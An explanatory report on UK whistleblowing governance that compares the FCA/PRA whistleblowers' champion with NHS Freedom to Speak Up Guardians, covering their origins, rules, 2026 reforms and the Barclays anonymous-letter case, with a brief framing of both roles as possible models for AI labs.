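# Whistleblowers' champions in UK finance and Freedom to Speak Up Guardians in the NHS as models for AI labs

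## Where the two roles came from and how they differ

A speak-up role gives a named person a formal duty to receive workers' concerns or to oversee how an organisation handles them. The UK has two such roles on a large scale. All but the smallest UK banks and insurers must have a whistleblowers' champion, a senior person who answers to the country's two main financial regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), for the integrity of the firm's whistleblowing arrangements. The champion is normally a non-executive director, a board member who does not manage the firm day to day. In England, every National Health Service (NHS) trust, a public body that runs hospitals or other health services, must have a Freedom to Speak Up Guardian, whom any worker can approach with a concern. Both roles are possible models for AI labs, the companies that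 develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, where employees are also likely to be the first to see that something is wrong.

### Why workers stay silent

Sir Robert Francis, a senior barrister, reviewed whistleblowing in the NHS in *Freedom to Speak Up* (2015) and gathered evidence on why health workers keep quiet about danger. Some worried about looking disloyal or becoming known as a snitch, but the two reasons that stood out were fear of what speaking up would do to them and their careers, and a belief that nobody would act. The Financial Conduct Authority's *Whistleblowing in deposit-takers, PRA-designated investment firms and insurers* (2015) opens with the same fear of suffering personally as a reason people in finance may hold back.

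What they fear is usually called detriment, meaning harm done to a worker for raising a concern, such as dismissal, exclusion or a blocked promotion. The Employment Rights Act 1996, as amended by the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998, gives a worker who makes a "protected disclosure" the right not to suffer detriment from the employer. Francis thought this protection weak in practice, because remedies are available only after the harm has happened, are hard to win, and often come too late to mean much. A worker who suffers detriment has no recourse except an employment tribunal, and most don't want to take legal action; they want to know that patients are safe and to get on with their jobs. Parliament was strengthening the law in these years, though a tribunal can still act only after the harm is done. An article from the University of New South Wales, CLMR's *Parliamentary Commission Enables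 But Will It Be Blown?*, describes amendments that freed workers from having to prove good faith and made employers liable when colleagues bullied a whistleblower.

It is harder to establish how many workers hold back. In the 2013 NHS staff survey, 72 per cent of respondents were confident that it was safe to raise a concern, so more than a quarter were not. Over 600 individuals wrote to Francis, and the vast majority described bad experiences, including counter-allegations and disciplinary action. People with a bad experience are presumably more likely to write in, so the letters cannot show how often detriment occurs. Francis relied on the consistent pattern across the accounts, while accepting that some cases looked quite different from the other side. The true rate of detriment may matter less to whether workers stay silent than one would think, since a worker deciding whether to speak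 probably goes by what happened to the last colleague who did.

Workers normally take concerns to their line manager, and Francis acknowledged that people across the NHS raise and resolve concerns every day. The arrangement breaks down when the concern reflects on management. A dangerous incident may point to a shortage of staff or equipment for which some level of management is responsible, and where blame is habitual, the people implicated tend to defend themselves. Employers told Francis that some staff raise concerns to head off action over their own poor performance. He accepted that this may happen, but concluded that suspicion about motives had for too long been an excuse for not examining the safety problem. He thought lawyers could make matters worse because their advice to NHS organisations concentrated on defeating a possible tribunal claim. A worker who raised a concern about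 patients could end up facing a disciplinary process.

A hotline lets staff bypass their manager, and it can protect the caller's name. It does less to counter the sense that nothing happens when people speak up, which is, on Francis's evidence, a major deterrent. Anonymous reports can be harder to investigate, and a caller who leaves no contact details will usually hear nothing back. A later review of banks, the Financial Conduct Authority's *Retail and Wholesale Banking*, describes a hotline whose outside provider kept callers' contact details from the firm, so that the firm could keep communicating with callers without learning who they were. But contributors to Francis's review complained repeatedly that they had nobody to turn to for support, before they spoke up or afterwards, and a hotline offers little support through months of investigation. It also gives nobody at the top of the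 organisation a personal reason to care what happens to the calls.

### The banking commission and the champion

The champion role began as an answer to that last problem. Parliament set up the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards in July 2012, after the LIBOR scandal. Some banks had manipulated LIBOR, a benchmark interest rate based on banks' estimates of their own borrowing costs, by submitting false figures. The Commission had ten members, all MPs or members of the House of Lords, and was chaired by the Conservative MP Andrew Tyrie. When it published its final report in June 2013, Tyrie complained that senior bankers had continued to shelter behind "an accountability firewall", according to UK Parliament's *Banking Commission publishes report on changing banking for good* (2013).

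The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards' report *Changing banking for good* (2013) complains throughout that top bankers had escaped blame for failures under their leadership by pleading ignorance or pointing to collective decisions. The Commission's remedy was to assign each key responsibility in a bank to one named senior person, who would keep it even after delegating the work. Whistleblowing became one of those responsibilities. Hardly anyone had reported the manipulation of LIBOR, even though it was prolonged and blatant. The Commission was shocked that so many people had ignored misbehaviour, and it treated the rarity of whistleblowing as itself a sign of bad governance.

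The Commission therefore recommended that every bank give a non-executive board member, preferably the chairman, specific responsibility for its whistleblowing regime. This director would have to make sure that the procedures were robust and that complaints went up to the right level, and would be personally accountable for protecting whistleblowers against detriment. Each bank could decide how to provide that protection, but the Commission gave the example of requiring the director to approve any significant decision about a whistleblower's employment, such as a change of pay or role, or disciplinary action. If a whistleblower later complained to the regulator of detriment, the director would have to satisfy the regulator that the firm had acted properly.

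Some of the Commission's other proposals went further than a complaints procedure usually does. It wanted banks to give employees a way to voice discomfort about a product or practice without alleging wrongdoing, so that somebody would notice when unease built up in one area. It wanted regulators to inspect firms' whistleblowing records periodically. It also wanted the regulator to be able to make a firm compensate a whistleblower, without a tribunal, where enforcement action had revealed mistreatment. It criticised the FCA, whose evidence it thought showed little appreciation of the personal dilemma whistleblowers face.

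The FCA consulted on rules in February 2015 and published the final version that October. Of the 50 responses, 21 came from regulated firms. Most respondents favoured a champion, a sizeable minority thought existing oversight was enough, and many objected that the FCA had given the champion tasks unsuitable for a non-executive director. The FCA adjusted the role to meet that objection, which left it quite different from the Commission's example. In its later review of banks, the FCA describes the champion's purpose as senior oversight of the whistleblowing arrangements, including those that protect whistleblowers from victimisation, and of an annual report to the board. Overseeing a policy on victimisation is a lighter task than approving each decision about one employee's pay. The Commission had also asked banks to write a duty to report wrongdoing into contracts and codes of conduct, but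 the FCA chose not to impose a regulatory duty on staff to blow the whistle.

The rules cover banks, building societies and credit unions with assets of at least £250 million, investment firms designated by the PRA, and insurers subject to Solvency II, the European solvency rules. They serve as guidance for the other firms the FCA regulates. Champions took up their responsibility on 7 March 2016, six months before the rest of the whistleblowing rules applied, and oversaw their firms' preparations in the meantime. The wider reform that the Commission had called for took effect on the same day. It is now the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, under which named individuals in financial firms answer to the regulators for stated responsibilities.

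### The Mid Staffordshire inquiry and the Freedom to Speak Up review

The NHS role came out of a scandal over care at the Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust between 2005 and 2009. Robert Francis led both the public inquiry into that scandal and the later review that proposed the guardians, so people often confuse the two.

Francis had already led an earlier inquiry, which in 2010 exposed the failures of care. The Health Foundation's *'The Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust Public Inquiry' final report* explains that the government then accepted his recommendation to hold a second, wider inquiry. This public inquiry, held under the Inquiries Act 2005, examined how the bodies that commissioned, supervised and regulated the hospital's services had monitored it between January 2005 and March 2009, according to the official page for the *Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust Public Inquiry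 2013*. Francis considered evidence from over 250 witnesses and more than a million pages of documents. He published his report, with 290 recommendations, on 6 February 2013.

The inquiry found that hundreds of people had suffered terribly and unnecessarily while the system around the hospital ignored the warning signs. The regional health authority and the Department of Health had both scrutinised the organisation when it applied for foundation status, which gives an NHS trust more freedom from central control, and local scrutiny committees had detected no systemic failings. Mortality rates showed part of the problem, but Patient Safety Learning's *Report of the Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust Public Inquiry* (2013) attributes the discovery mainly to the persistence of a group of patients and those close to them. Its account of the discovery does not mention staff, who saw the wards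 every day.

The Freedom to Speak Up review came two years later. The Health Secretary, Jeremy Hunt, commissioned it because of concern about the reporting culture across the NHS in England. Francis wrote in *Freedom to Speak Up* that it was not the public inquiry some people had demanded, and that it was not his job to investigate or judge individual cases. The review examined how organisations across the NHS treat staff who raise concerns, whereas the inquiry had examined why outside bodies missed a disaster at one organisation. Francis drew on the letters, surveys answered by more than 19,500 people, and meetings with over 300. His report of 11 February 2015 set out 20 principles, with actions under each.

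Francis drew on posts that some NHS trusts had already created, with names such as "cultural ambassador" or "patient safety ombudsman". The people in these posts gave staff independent advice and could approach anyone in the organisation, including the chief executive. They could keep attention on the safety issue, see that the organisation investigated promptly, and watch for repercussions against the person who had spoken up. If a worker already faced action over performance, they could also act as an honest broker by confirming that the action had begun before the worker raised the concern. Francis saw merit in having such a person in every NHS organisation under a common title, so that staff who changed employer would know at once where to go. At a minimum, he wrote, there had to be someone whom staff recognised as independent and impartial, with expertise, dedicated time and the authority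 to speak to anyone inside or outside the trust.

Yet he stopped short of making the guardian compulsory, because he believed boards should decide what suited their own organisation. The government was less hesitant, and a month later the Department of Health's *Consultation on the implementation of the recommendations, principles and actions* (2015) described the review as setting out the need for a guardian in every local NHS healthcare organisation. It gave as one model a nurse at Mid Staffordshire who already spent part of her time doing the job. By the time Jones, Maben and colleagues published *Implementation of 'Freedom to Speak Up Guardians' in NHS acute and mental health trusts* (2022), every NHS trust in England had the role, but there was only broad guidance on it and it took many different forms.

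Francis's text has the chief executive appoint the guardian "to act in a genuinely independent capacity", but a serious concern may embarrass the chief executive. The Department of Health evidently saw this problem, because it asked in the consultation whether guardians should report to their own chief executive or to a new Independent National Officer. Francis had proposed this officer to support guardians and to review cases that an organisation had handled badly. He did not want a national body to take over the concerns themselves, because he thought this would bring delay and bureaucracy. The National Guardian's Office, which broadly followed his proposal, operated from 2016 until it closed in 2026.

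### Overseeing a system and receiving concerns

Suppose a nurse believes a ward is dangerously short of staff at night, and a bank employee believes colleagues are misleading customers. The nurse can go to the guardian, who listens, passes the concern on and follows it up. The bank employee will normally use a hotline or another internal channel and may never meet the champion. The champion sits on the board and oversees how well that channel works, including whether the bank assessed the report properly, kept the employee's name confidential and protected the employee from retaliation.

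The distinction between the roles is not absolute. The Financial Conduct Authority found one bank whose champion had contacted whistleblowers to learn whether they had suffered for speaking up. In the NHS, Francis wanted each board to nominate a non-executive director as well as a guardian. The director would receive concerns from employees or the guardian and report on them to the board. Francis evidently thought one person could not do both jobs, or should not have to.

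A champion depends on the information that reaches the board. If staff are too frightened to use the hotline, the annual report will show few cases, just as it might at a healthy firm. (Among the annual reports that the FCA reviewed, those with too little analysis came particularly from firms with fewer cases.) A guardian is much better placed to hear about staff's fear, but people higher up make the decisions that would remove its cause.

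| | Whistleblowers' champion | Freedom to Speak Up Guardian |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds it | A senior person, normally a non-executive director | A person inside the NHS organisation, full-time or alongside another job |
| Who appoints | The firm | The chief executive, in Francis's design |
| Whom it serves | The board and the regulators, who need to know that the arrangements work | Workers who have a concern or have already raised one |
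| To whom it reports | The board; the champion also answers to the FCA and PRA | The chief executive, in the original plan; the government also considered a national officer |
| What it cannot do | Make staff report inside the firm before they approach the FCA or PRA | Order managers to act on a concern, or reverse detriment |

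## What the whistleblowers' champion must do

The champion's duties come from two rulebooks, because the FCA and the PRA both regulate the firms concerned. The fuller text is *SYSC 18 Whistleblowing*, a chapter of the FCA Handbook. Section 18.3 lists what a firm's whistleblowing arrangements must include, and section 18.4 sets out the champion's role. The Handbook marks binding rules with an R and guidance with a G. Several of the best-known features of the champion's role are guidance, which shows what the FCA expects but leaves a firm some room to do otherwise.

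### Which firms need a champion, and who can be one

The £250 million threshold for banks, building societies and credit unions applies to a five-year average, so a firm does not move in and out of the rules with each set of accounts. Firms that follow the chapter voluntarily may adapt it to their size.

UK branches of overseas banks do not need a champion. When the FCA consulted in 2015, some respondents pointed out that a branch has no board of its own for oversight, and that it is hard to hide who made a report in a small office. A branch must still tell its UK staff that they may report to the regulators. If its group also owns a UK bank that the regime covers, the branch must tell staff about that bank's whistleblowing arrangements and say that they may use them.

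A UK bank covered by the rules must allocate the champion's responsibility to a senior manager, meaning someone in a senior role for which the regulators approve candidates. An insurer must appoint a director or senior manager. Neither rule mentions non-executive directors. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) says in guidance that it expects a firm to choose one, but would not expect a firm without any to appoint one just for this purpose. The FCA said more firmly in its 2015 policy statement that the champion "will be" a non-executive director, but the legal text allows a firm with a good reason to choose somebody else.

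A financial group may appoint a champion from one of its companies to cover staff in another. The FCA said it would not object to one champion covering several ring-fenced banks, the retail banks that the law separates from the riskier parts of their groups. The champion may be based in any country, provided he or she can do the job effectively.

### The champion's duty

Under the central rule, a firm must make the champion responsible for "ensuring and overseeing the integrity, independence and effectiveness" of its whistleblowing policies and procedures, including those that protect whistleblowers from victimisation. The FCA does not define these three terms. Presumably, independence means that people accused in a report cannot steer the investigation, and effectiveness means that a serious concern reaches someone who can act on it.

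"Ensuring" is a stronger word than "overseeing", since a director could oversee a bad system without improving it. But under the guidance, the champion need not have a day-to-day role in handling disclosures. Both can be true if the champion must make sure that managers fix faults but doesn't have to fix them personally.

The procedures must handle a wide range of reports. The FCA's term, "reportable concern", includes anything that could be the subject of a protected disclosure, any breach of the firm's own policies and any behaviour likely to damage its reputation or finances. Of the 35 respondents who commented on this breadth in 2015, 30 supported it. Others feared that trivial complaints would distract from serious ones. The FCA accepted that grievances and customer complaints usually belong elsewhere, but kept the whistleblowing channel open as a last resort for people who had tried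 the other routes without success.

A firm must accept confidential and anonymous reports in more than one way. It must assess each concern, escalate it where appropriate (if need be to the FCA or PRA), keep records of what it did, and give the whistleblower feedback where feasible. It must also take reasonable measures to prevent victimisation. The PRA's *Whistleblowing* rules for banks and for insurers also require the internal channel to be "specific, independent and autonomous". An outside company may run the channel, but the firm remains responsible for it.

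Under FCA guidance, the champion should have enough authority, independence, information and resources to oversee all this, including training and independent legal advice. The PRA's supervisory statement on whistleblowing is much the same. The legal advice may be the most valuable of these, because the firm's own lawyers may be preparing to defend it against the whistleblower. Francis found in the NHS how far preparing such a defence can distort the advice an organisation receives. The FCA also says that staff who operate the channel should learn how to help the champion when asked. Neither regulator sets a budget or a minimum amount of time for the role.

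### Reports to the board and the regulators

At least once a year, the firm must give its board a report on how well its whistleblowing arrangements work, without compromising the confidentiality of individual whistleblowers. The champion oversees the report's preparation but does not have to write it. The regulators can ask to see the report, but the firm need not publish it. The FCA left the content to each firm after eight respondents doubted its suggestions and feared that collecting data about whistleblowers would discourage people from speaking up. The only specific item the PRA expects is details of any employment tribunal cases the firm has lost that involved whistleblowers.

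A firm must also promptly report to the FCA each case that it contested and lost, where the tribunal found that a worker had suffered detriment or been unfairly dismissed for making a protected disclosure. This rule covers only cases that reach a judgment. Several respondents wanted firms to report settlements too, because otherwise the rule could push firms to settle early, and another wanted firms to report every whistleblower's claim, whoever won. The FCA did not adopt either suggestion, so a firm that settles every claim has nothing to report under this rule.

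The FCA requires every settlement agreement with a worker to make clear that nothing in it prevents a protected disclosure. Firms may not ask workers to warrant that they have made no such disclosure, or that they know of nothing that could form the basis of one. Two respondents had complained about these warranties, under which a worker who later spoke up risked a claim for breach of contract. The PRA's rules also cover employment contracts, and they forbid terms that discourage a disclosure as well as terms that prevent one.

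Staff must also know that they can go straight to a regulator. The FCA's original 2015 rules required every covered firm to tell its UK employees that they could report to the FCA or PRA without first reporting internally. The current version of that FCA rule covers only overseas banks with UK branches. The PRA's rules require UK banks and insurers to tell all workers that they may go "directly" to either regulator with anything that would be the subject of a protected disclosure, and to explain how. This covers slightly less than the FCA's "reportable concern", but workers still don't need the firm's permission or have to try the hotline first. Many respondents to the 2015 consultation wanted firms to encourage staff to report internally first. Firms may still do that, as long as staff know they have the choice.

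### The dispute over the design

Of the 44 respondents who answered the FCA's question about the champion, 28 favoured the role, 5 opposed it and 11 only commented. Some of those 11 were probably among the "sizeable minority" who thought the role unnecessary.

Many of the opponents argued that the whole board should be responsible for whistleblowing, as the UK's Corporate Governance Code then provided, and that other senior people might pay less attention if one director took charge. This worry is reasonable, but a parliamentary inquiry had recently complained that bankers used collective decisions to escape blame. The PRA answered that individual and collective responsibility can coexist, according to *The whistleblowers' champion* by the law firm Simmons & Simmons. The champion makes sure that the annual report reaches the board, and the whole board must then consider it and decide whether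 to act.

Others thought the champion would be too remote to reassure a frightened employee. The FCA's draft guidance had partly met this objection by expecting the champion to be open to direct approaches from whistleblowers. But several respondents called this unrealistic in a large firm and warned of conflicts of interest. A director who has taken up an employee's case is not well placed to judge afterwards whether the firm handled it properly.

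Respondents complained that the FCA had given the champion executive tasks, such as preparing the annual report and notifying the regulator of tribunal judgments. Some pointed out that the report might comment on the champion's own performance. Several wanted to take the role away from non-executives altogether, or at least from those with responsibilities under the new senior managers' regime, who already had a heavy workload. Two respondents wanted to give it to the chairman.

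The FCA kept the champion as a non-executive but removed the executive work from the role. The firm now prepares the report and notifies the FCA of lost cases, while the champion oversees both tasks. The FCA deleted the guidance about whistleblowers approaching the champion directly and said only that a champion contacted by a whistleblower will have to "consider an appropriate course of action". It also dropped a specific reference to monitoring whistleblowers for signs of victimisation. Eight respondents had argued that open-ended monitoring would be hard to carry out, that some whistleblowers would not want it, and that it might reveal their identities. One suggestion was to contact a sample of whistleblowers instead, or to invite them to report detriment themselves, but the FCA put neither idea in the rules.

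These changes made the role easier to fill and answered the valid objection that a director who runs a system cannot oversee it independently. They also removed most of the champion's contact with whistleblowers. Several respondents had objected that "whistleblowers' champion" was the wrong title for someone who would not advocate for whistleblowers, and suggested "whistleblowing champion". The final role fits their description better than it fits the original title, but the FCA kept that title in the rules and told firms they need not use it.

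### An example: a trader reports mispriced assets

Suppose in March a trader at a large UK bank notices that her desk values some rarely traded bonds well above any price a buyer would pay. The desk is reporting profits it hasn't made, and her manager's bonus depends on them. She rings the bank's hotline and asks the bank to keep her name confidential.

The whistleblowing team records the call and decides that it is a whistleblowing case rather than a personal grievance. It gives the case to investigators from outside the trading division. They compare the desk's valuations with recent trades and outside quotes, read the desk's messages, and interview several traders so that no one can tell who made the report. They also hear the manager's side, since the FCA expects firms to treat an accused person fairly. By June they conclude that the bonds are overvalued by £40 million. The finance department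 corrects the accounts, executives begin disciplinary action, and the bank informs the regulators. The whistleblowing team tells the trader as much as it can about the outcome.

The champion may not have heard about the case yet. No rule in SYSC 18 requires the firm to tell the champion about an individual case when it arrives. A well-run bank would surely brief the champion on a case this large, and the champion can always ask, but the rules guarantee only the annual report. If the board receives that report each January, it comes ten months after the call. Because the report must protect the trader's identity, her case may appear only as a short anonymous summary or as part of a figure in a table.

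The champion has to examine how the bank handled the trader's report, but does not decide whether the bonds were mispriced or whether the manager should be dismissed. The champion has to ask whether the investigators were really independent of the trading desk, whether anyone leaked the trader's name, and whether she heard back. If the answers are unsatisfactory, the champion has to see that the bank changes its procedures.

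In December the same manager, still in post while the disciplinary case continues, gives the trader a poor appraisal, and her bonus falls by half. The champion is responsible for the policies meant to prevent this, but has no duty under the rules to decide whether the cut was fair and no express power to reverse it. Under the arrangement the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards gave as an example, the bank would have needed the champion's approval to cut her pay.

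The trader could complain again through the hotline or write to the champion, who would have to consider what to do and might properly pass the letter to the whistleblowing team. If she goes to an employment tribunal and wins, the bank must promptly tell the FCA, and the PRA expects the case to appear in the next annual report. If the bank pays her to settle the day before the hearing, neither is required. She could have gone to the FCA or PRA at any stage, including before she first called the hotline.

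### Personal accountability

The champion is nonetheless more exposed than an ordinary committee member. Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, a firm keeps a "statement of responsibilities" for each senior manager. Whistleblowing is one of the responsibilities the regulators prescribe, so a bank must assign it to a senior manager. If the whistleblowing arrangements fail, the regulators know who was responsible for overseeing them.

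Senior managers must also follow conduct rules. One that bears directly on the champion, quoted in the FCA's *Senior Managers & Certification Regime Review* (2026), requires them to take "reasonable steps" to ensure that the business they are responsible for complies with regulatory requirements. A champion is therefore not automatically at fault whenever a manager mistreats a whistleblower. The PRA considers, among other things, how long the person had been in the role and how much time they had to act. In the example, a champion who had never asked how the bank protects whistleblowers at bonus time would be in a much weaker position than one who had asked, found a gap and pressed for a remedy.

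The other conduct rule requires senior managers to disclose appropriately any information that the FCA or PRA would reasonably expect to be told. The champion does not decide cases but still has this duty. A champion who learns that the bank has overstated its assets by £40 million, and that executives do not intend to tell the regulators, cannot leave the matter to others.

Retaliation can also have consequences for the managers who carry it out. The FCA says it would treat evidence of detriment to a whistleblower as serious, and that it could call into question whether the firm or the staff concerned are "fit and proper", the standard people must meet to hold regulated roles. This guidance applies to every firm the FCA regulates, whether or not it needs a champion. SYSC 18 does not make the champion answer to the regulator for each complaint of detriment, although the Commission had wanted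 this.

### The reforms of 2026

In April 2026 the FCA and PRA published the first phase of a reform meant to make the Senior Managers and Certification Regime cheaper to run. This phase does not change the champion's duties. The FCA amended other chapters of its Handbook, and the PRA's *Review of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR)* (2026) does not list the whistleblowing rules among those amended. It does list the rules on allocating responsibilities, but none of the changes the PRA describes in its overview concerns the champion.

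The FCA added guidance on who should hold each prescribed responsibility. For whistleblowing, it repeats that it expects a non-executive director, then lists the roles whose holders it would generally find "harder to justify". They include the chief executive, the finance and risk chiefs, and the heads of compliance and internal audit. The last two are the obvious candidates in a firm that wants to give the job to whoever already runs the hotline, so the guidance discourages that choice. A firm can depart from the guidance for a good reason, which the FCA may ask it to explain, and the FCA accepts that small, simple firms may be unable to follow it.

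Two smaller changes could make the record of who is responsible less clear. The FCA now accepts more openly that a large, complex firm may split a prescribed responsibility between two senior managers, provided that it leaves no gaps. Its example is a split that follows how executives divide the business between them, which hardly suits a champion, who should be independent of the business. Firms also now have up to six months to notify the regulators of changes to statements of responsibilities. If one approved director takes over from another as champion, the regulators could have an out-of-date name on file for much of that time.

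The second phase is harder to assess. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) confirmed the government's plans for it on 22 April, and the law firm HFW reported in *Key update on SM&CR reforms* (2026) that the government, the FCA and the PRA want to halve the regime's overall burden. The best-known proposal, according to another law firm, Lewis Silkin (2026), is to take the Certification Regime out of primary legislation so that the regulators can replace it with something lighter. This would not affect the champion directly, because certification is firms' own annual check that staff below senior manager level are fit for their jobs.

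The plan to cut the number of senior roles that need the regulators' advance approval matters more. Champions are senior managers, and their accountability depends partly on that approval. If the regulators stopped approving some non-executive roles, they would have to decide whether the people in them could still be champions and which conduct rules would apply to them. The FCA has warned that its new guidance on prescribed responsibilities may be short-lived, because the second phase could change the responsibilities. None of the published plans singles out whistleblowing. In April the FCA expected to consult on the details later in 2026, if the Treasury's changes to the law went ahead.

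## How independent the champions proved

Two years after its whistleblowing rules took full effect, the FCA reviewed how banks had applied them. It published the results in November 2018, according to Out-Law's *FCA highlights whistleblowing areas of improvement for FS firms* (2018). Six months earlier, it had fined Barclays' chief executive for trying to identify who wrote an anonymous letter. The review and the Barclays case give rather different impressions of the value of a champion's independence.

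### The FCA's review of 2018

The FCA reviewed a range of retail banks and some wholesale banks, but no insurers. It looked at the banks' policies and procedures, the champion's role, the annual reports to the board, and training.

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) found that every bank had appointed a suitably senior and independent champion, and that these non-executives were providing independent oversight and raising the profile of whistleblowing. Most champions understood their responsibilities well, and some had done more than the rules require. Most of the banks had reviewed how well their arrangements worked, some with help from whistleblowing charities, and champions had initiated a number of these reviews. One champion contacted whistleblowers to ask whether they had suffered for speaking up, which was much like the monitoring that the FCA had dropped from its draft rules.

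The arrangements these champions oversaw were weaker. Many banks had not fully implemented the rules or had not thought them through. Most needed better investigation procedures to assess and escalate concerns consistently, and most gave managers and investigators the same training as everybody else. Some wrongly told staff that they had to raise a concern internally before going to the FCA. Some were only then preparing their first annual report to the board. A number could not show clearly how they would protect a whistleblower from victimisation. One bank did much better and monitored whistleblowers' employment records for 12 to 18 months after an investigation, which would have been long enough to catch the trader's bonus cut in the earlier example.

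These faults are hard to reconcile with the praise for the champions. Overseeing the annual report is one of a champion's few definite tasks, and anyone who compared the policy with the rules would notice that the policy misstated the right to approach the regulator. The most likely explanation is that the FCA judged independence largely by the champion's position, a test that a non-executive passes on the day of appointment. A supervisor reading documents would find it much harder to tell whether that person will stand up to a chief executive.

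The method has other weaknesses. The FCA was assessing the success of its own rules, and it relied on documents and on what the banks told it. The published summary reports no interviews with whistleblowers and does not give the number of banks, so readers cannot turn "most" and "some" into proportions. The FCA counted it as good practice that champions could explain why a speak-up culture matters, but any champion would surely have prepared that answer before meeting a regulator. The FCA also did not compare the banks with firms that had no champion, so the review does not measure what difference champions made. The criticisms are probably more reliable than the praise, because the banks had good reason to present themselves well and the FCA found the gaps anyway. The FCA has marked the review as historical since August 2025.

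### The anonymous letters at Barclays

Barclays appointed Mike Ashley, a non-executive director, as its champion in March 2016. It also had a dedicated whistleblowing team, with seven specialists in London, Birmingham and New York and three more staff in Mumbai and Tokyo. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2018) to Jes Staley, who had joined as chief executive on 1 December 2015, gives the fullest account of what happened next. The summary of the case in the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2018) is almost identical.

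On 21 June 2016 a board member received a letter from "John Q. Public", who claimed to represent a long-term institutional shareholder. The letter raised personal concerns about an executive Barclays had recently hired. It also questioned the hiring process and Staley's handling of the same concerns at a previous employer. The letter went to the compliance department that day, and the department's whistleblowing team opened a case.

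By 23 June Staley also had a copy of the letter, although its author had not sent him one. Two senior colleagues asked him to address the board about it. He told the directors that the personal issues were historic, that he had not made the decision to hire the executive, and that the executive was still a good appointment. The same day he emailed the letter to a friend outside the bank.

A second letter with similar concerns reached the New York office on 24 June, from people who said they were Barclays employees. Staley accepted that this one might count as whistleblowing and did not pursue it. He thought the first letter came from a malicious outsider, and he feared a campaign against his strategy of hiring senior people from competitors. On 28 June he asked the bank's security department to find out who had written the first letter. He thought the same people had probably written both,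 so tracing the first could also expose whoever wrote the second. The FCA considered that a careful chief executive would have seen this.

The next day Staley met his chief of staff and the heads of compliance, legal affairs and human resources. He was told that both letters might be whistleblowing cases and that he should not try to find out who wrote them. He was frustrated but agreed, and the whistleblowing team told the security department to stop.

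On 8 July the compliance department told Staley that the allegations about the hiring process appeared to be unsubstantiated, and that it would not try to identify the author in this case. Barclays' policy allowed only one exception to anonymity, where the whistleblowing team had found the allegations both false and malicious. Allegations that only appeared unsubstantiated fell well short of that, and in any case the decision belonged to the compliance department. Staley took the conversation to mean that the first letter was no longer a whistleblowing matter and that he could do as he saw fit. On 11 July he told the security department that he had clearance to resume.

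A Barclays employee in the United States then asked outside contacts for help. Hamblin (2019) reports in *NYDFS fines Barclays US$15 million for Staley's pursuit of informant* that one of them was a postal inspector, who was told that the letter was a threat to the bank and might involve a crime. By 27 July the contacts had supplied the date, time, place and cost of the postage. On 28 July Staley attended a board meeting at which the board noted how the whistleblowing policy applied to anonymous correspondence. By then the security department was trying to get video footage of the person buying the postage. It failed, and told Staley on 3 August that it could not identify the author. He asked whether there was any way to reply to the author, and learned two days later that there was not.

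### What the champion and the board did

Staley did not tell the board or the compliance, legal and human resources departments that he had restarted the search. The security department knew, and so did his own office, which had sent over a copy of the envelope. His chief of staff had heard the advice on 29 June. The New York State Department of Financial Services, which supervises Barclays' New York branch, was surprised that the chief of staff raised no objection in July, according to KYC360's *New lessons from the Barclays whistleblowing case*. Hamblin notes that the compliance department had not written down its warnings. After the 8 July call, the department recorded only that it had updated Staley and that no concerns remained.

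The FCA does not describe anything the champion did about the letters or the search. Its chronology mentions the role once, on 5 July, when the whistleblowing team sent the "Whistleblowers' Champion Monthly Report" for June to Staley, the chief executive whom the letters criticised. Its title suggests that the team wrote the report for the champion. The report listed the two letters as linked cases and described an anonymous letter alleging that an employee had previously behaved in a way contrary to the bank's values. A champion who relied on that description would not have known that the letters also concerned Staley, but Ashley probably did know, because Staley had discussed the first letter with the board.

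Ashley may have said or asked things in private that the FCA, which was investigating Staley, had no need to describe. But there is no sign that the champion discovered the search or stopped it. Executives' warnings on 29 June held it up for nearly two weeks. Barclays announced in April 2017 that its board had learned of the search early that year because another whistleblower, an employee, raised a concern partly about the adequacy of the whistleblowing procedures.

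The board then quickly hired the law firm Simmons & Simmons to investigate, put the deputy chairman, Sir Gerry Grimstone, in charge, and notified the regulators. Barclays did not explain why it chose Grimstone rather than the champion, but one good reason would be that the champion's own area of responsibility was in question.

The New York regulator was more critical of the board's conduct in June 2016. KYC360 reports that the regulator accepted that the directors had to ask Staley about the letter, but faulted them for not keeping him out of the investigation afterwards and for not actively supervising the case. Barclays had no adequate procedure for complaints that accused senior management or that reached a director. It had also exempted directors and its most senior managers from the annual whistleblowing training, an exemption that on its face covered the champion.

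How much of this counts against the role itself depends partly on the timing. Ashley had been champion for about three months when the first letter arrived, and the full rules took effect on 7 September 2016, a month after the search ended. Barclays' policy at the time protected only employees, whereas the new rules covered concerns raised by "any person", as the FCA pointed out. Staley thought the policy did not apply mainly because the author claimed to be a shareholder, a reason that would have failed under the new rules.

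Andrew Tyrie, then chair of the House of Commons Treasury Committee, called the case the "first proper test" of the accountability rules, as quoted in GoodCorporation's *Lessons to be learned* (2017). It was a premature test of the champion's role, but Ashley's task in those months was to oversee preparations for the new rules, and a bank should have known without a new rule not to send reports about a complaint to the person accused. Barclays later introduced procedures to prevent this, according to Cooley and Robinson's *New York Issues Whistleblower Guidance to All DFS-Regulated Institutions* (2019).

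### The penalties and the conditions on the bank

On 11 May 2018 the FCA fined Staley £321,200 and the PRA fined him £321,230, in their first case under the new regime for senior managers. Each regulator started from 10 per cent of his relevant annual income of about £4.59 million, then took off 30 per cent because he settled early. The Bank of England announced that the regulators had found that he did not act with due skill, care and diligence, but had not found that he lacked integrity. The FCA treated the breach as negligent and placed it on the second-lowest of its five levels of seriousness. According to Hamblin, Barclays also took back £500,000 of his bonus.

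Staley kept his job. Laming and Ching report in *A cultural shift is needed to believe the whistleblower* that critics saw this as light-touch treatment of senior executives. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2025) confirmed a ban on him holding senior management roles, but over a separate matter. Barclays disclosed that the two UK regulators took no enforcement action against the bank itself. The New York regulator, however, fined the bank $15 million in December 2018 for failing to put effective governance and controls around its whistleblowing programme.

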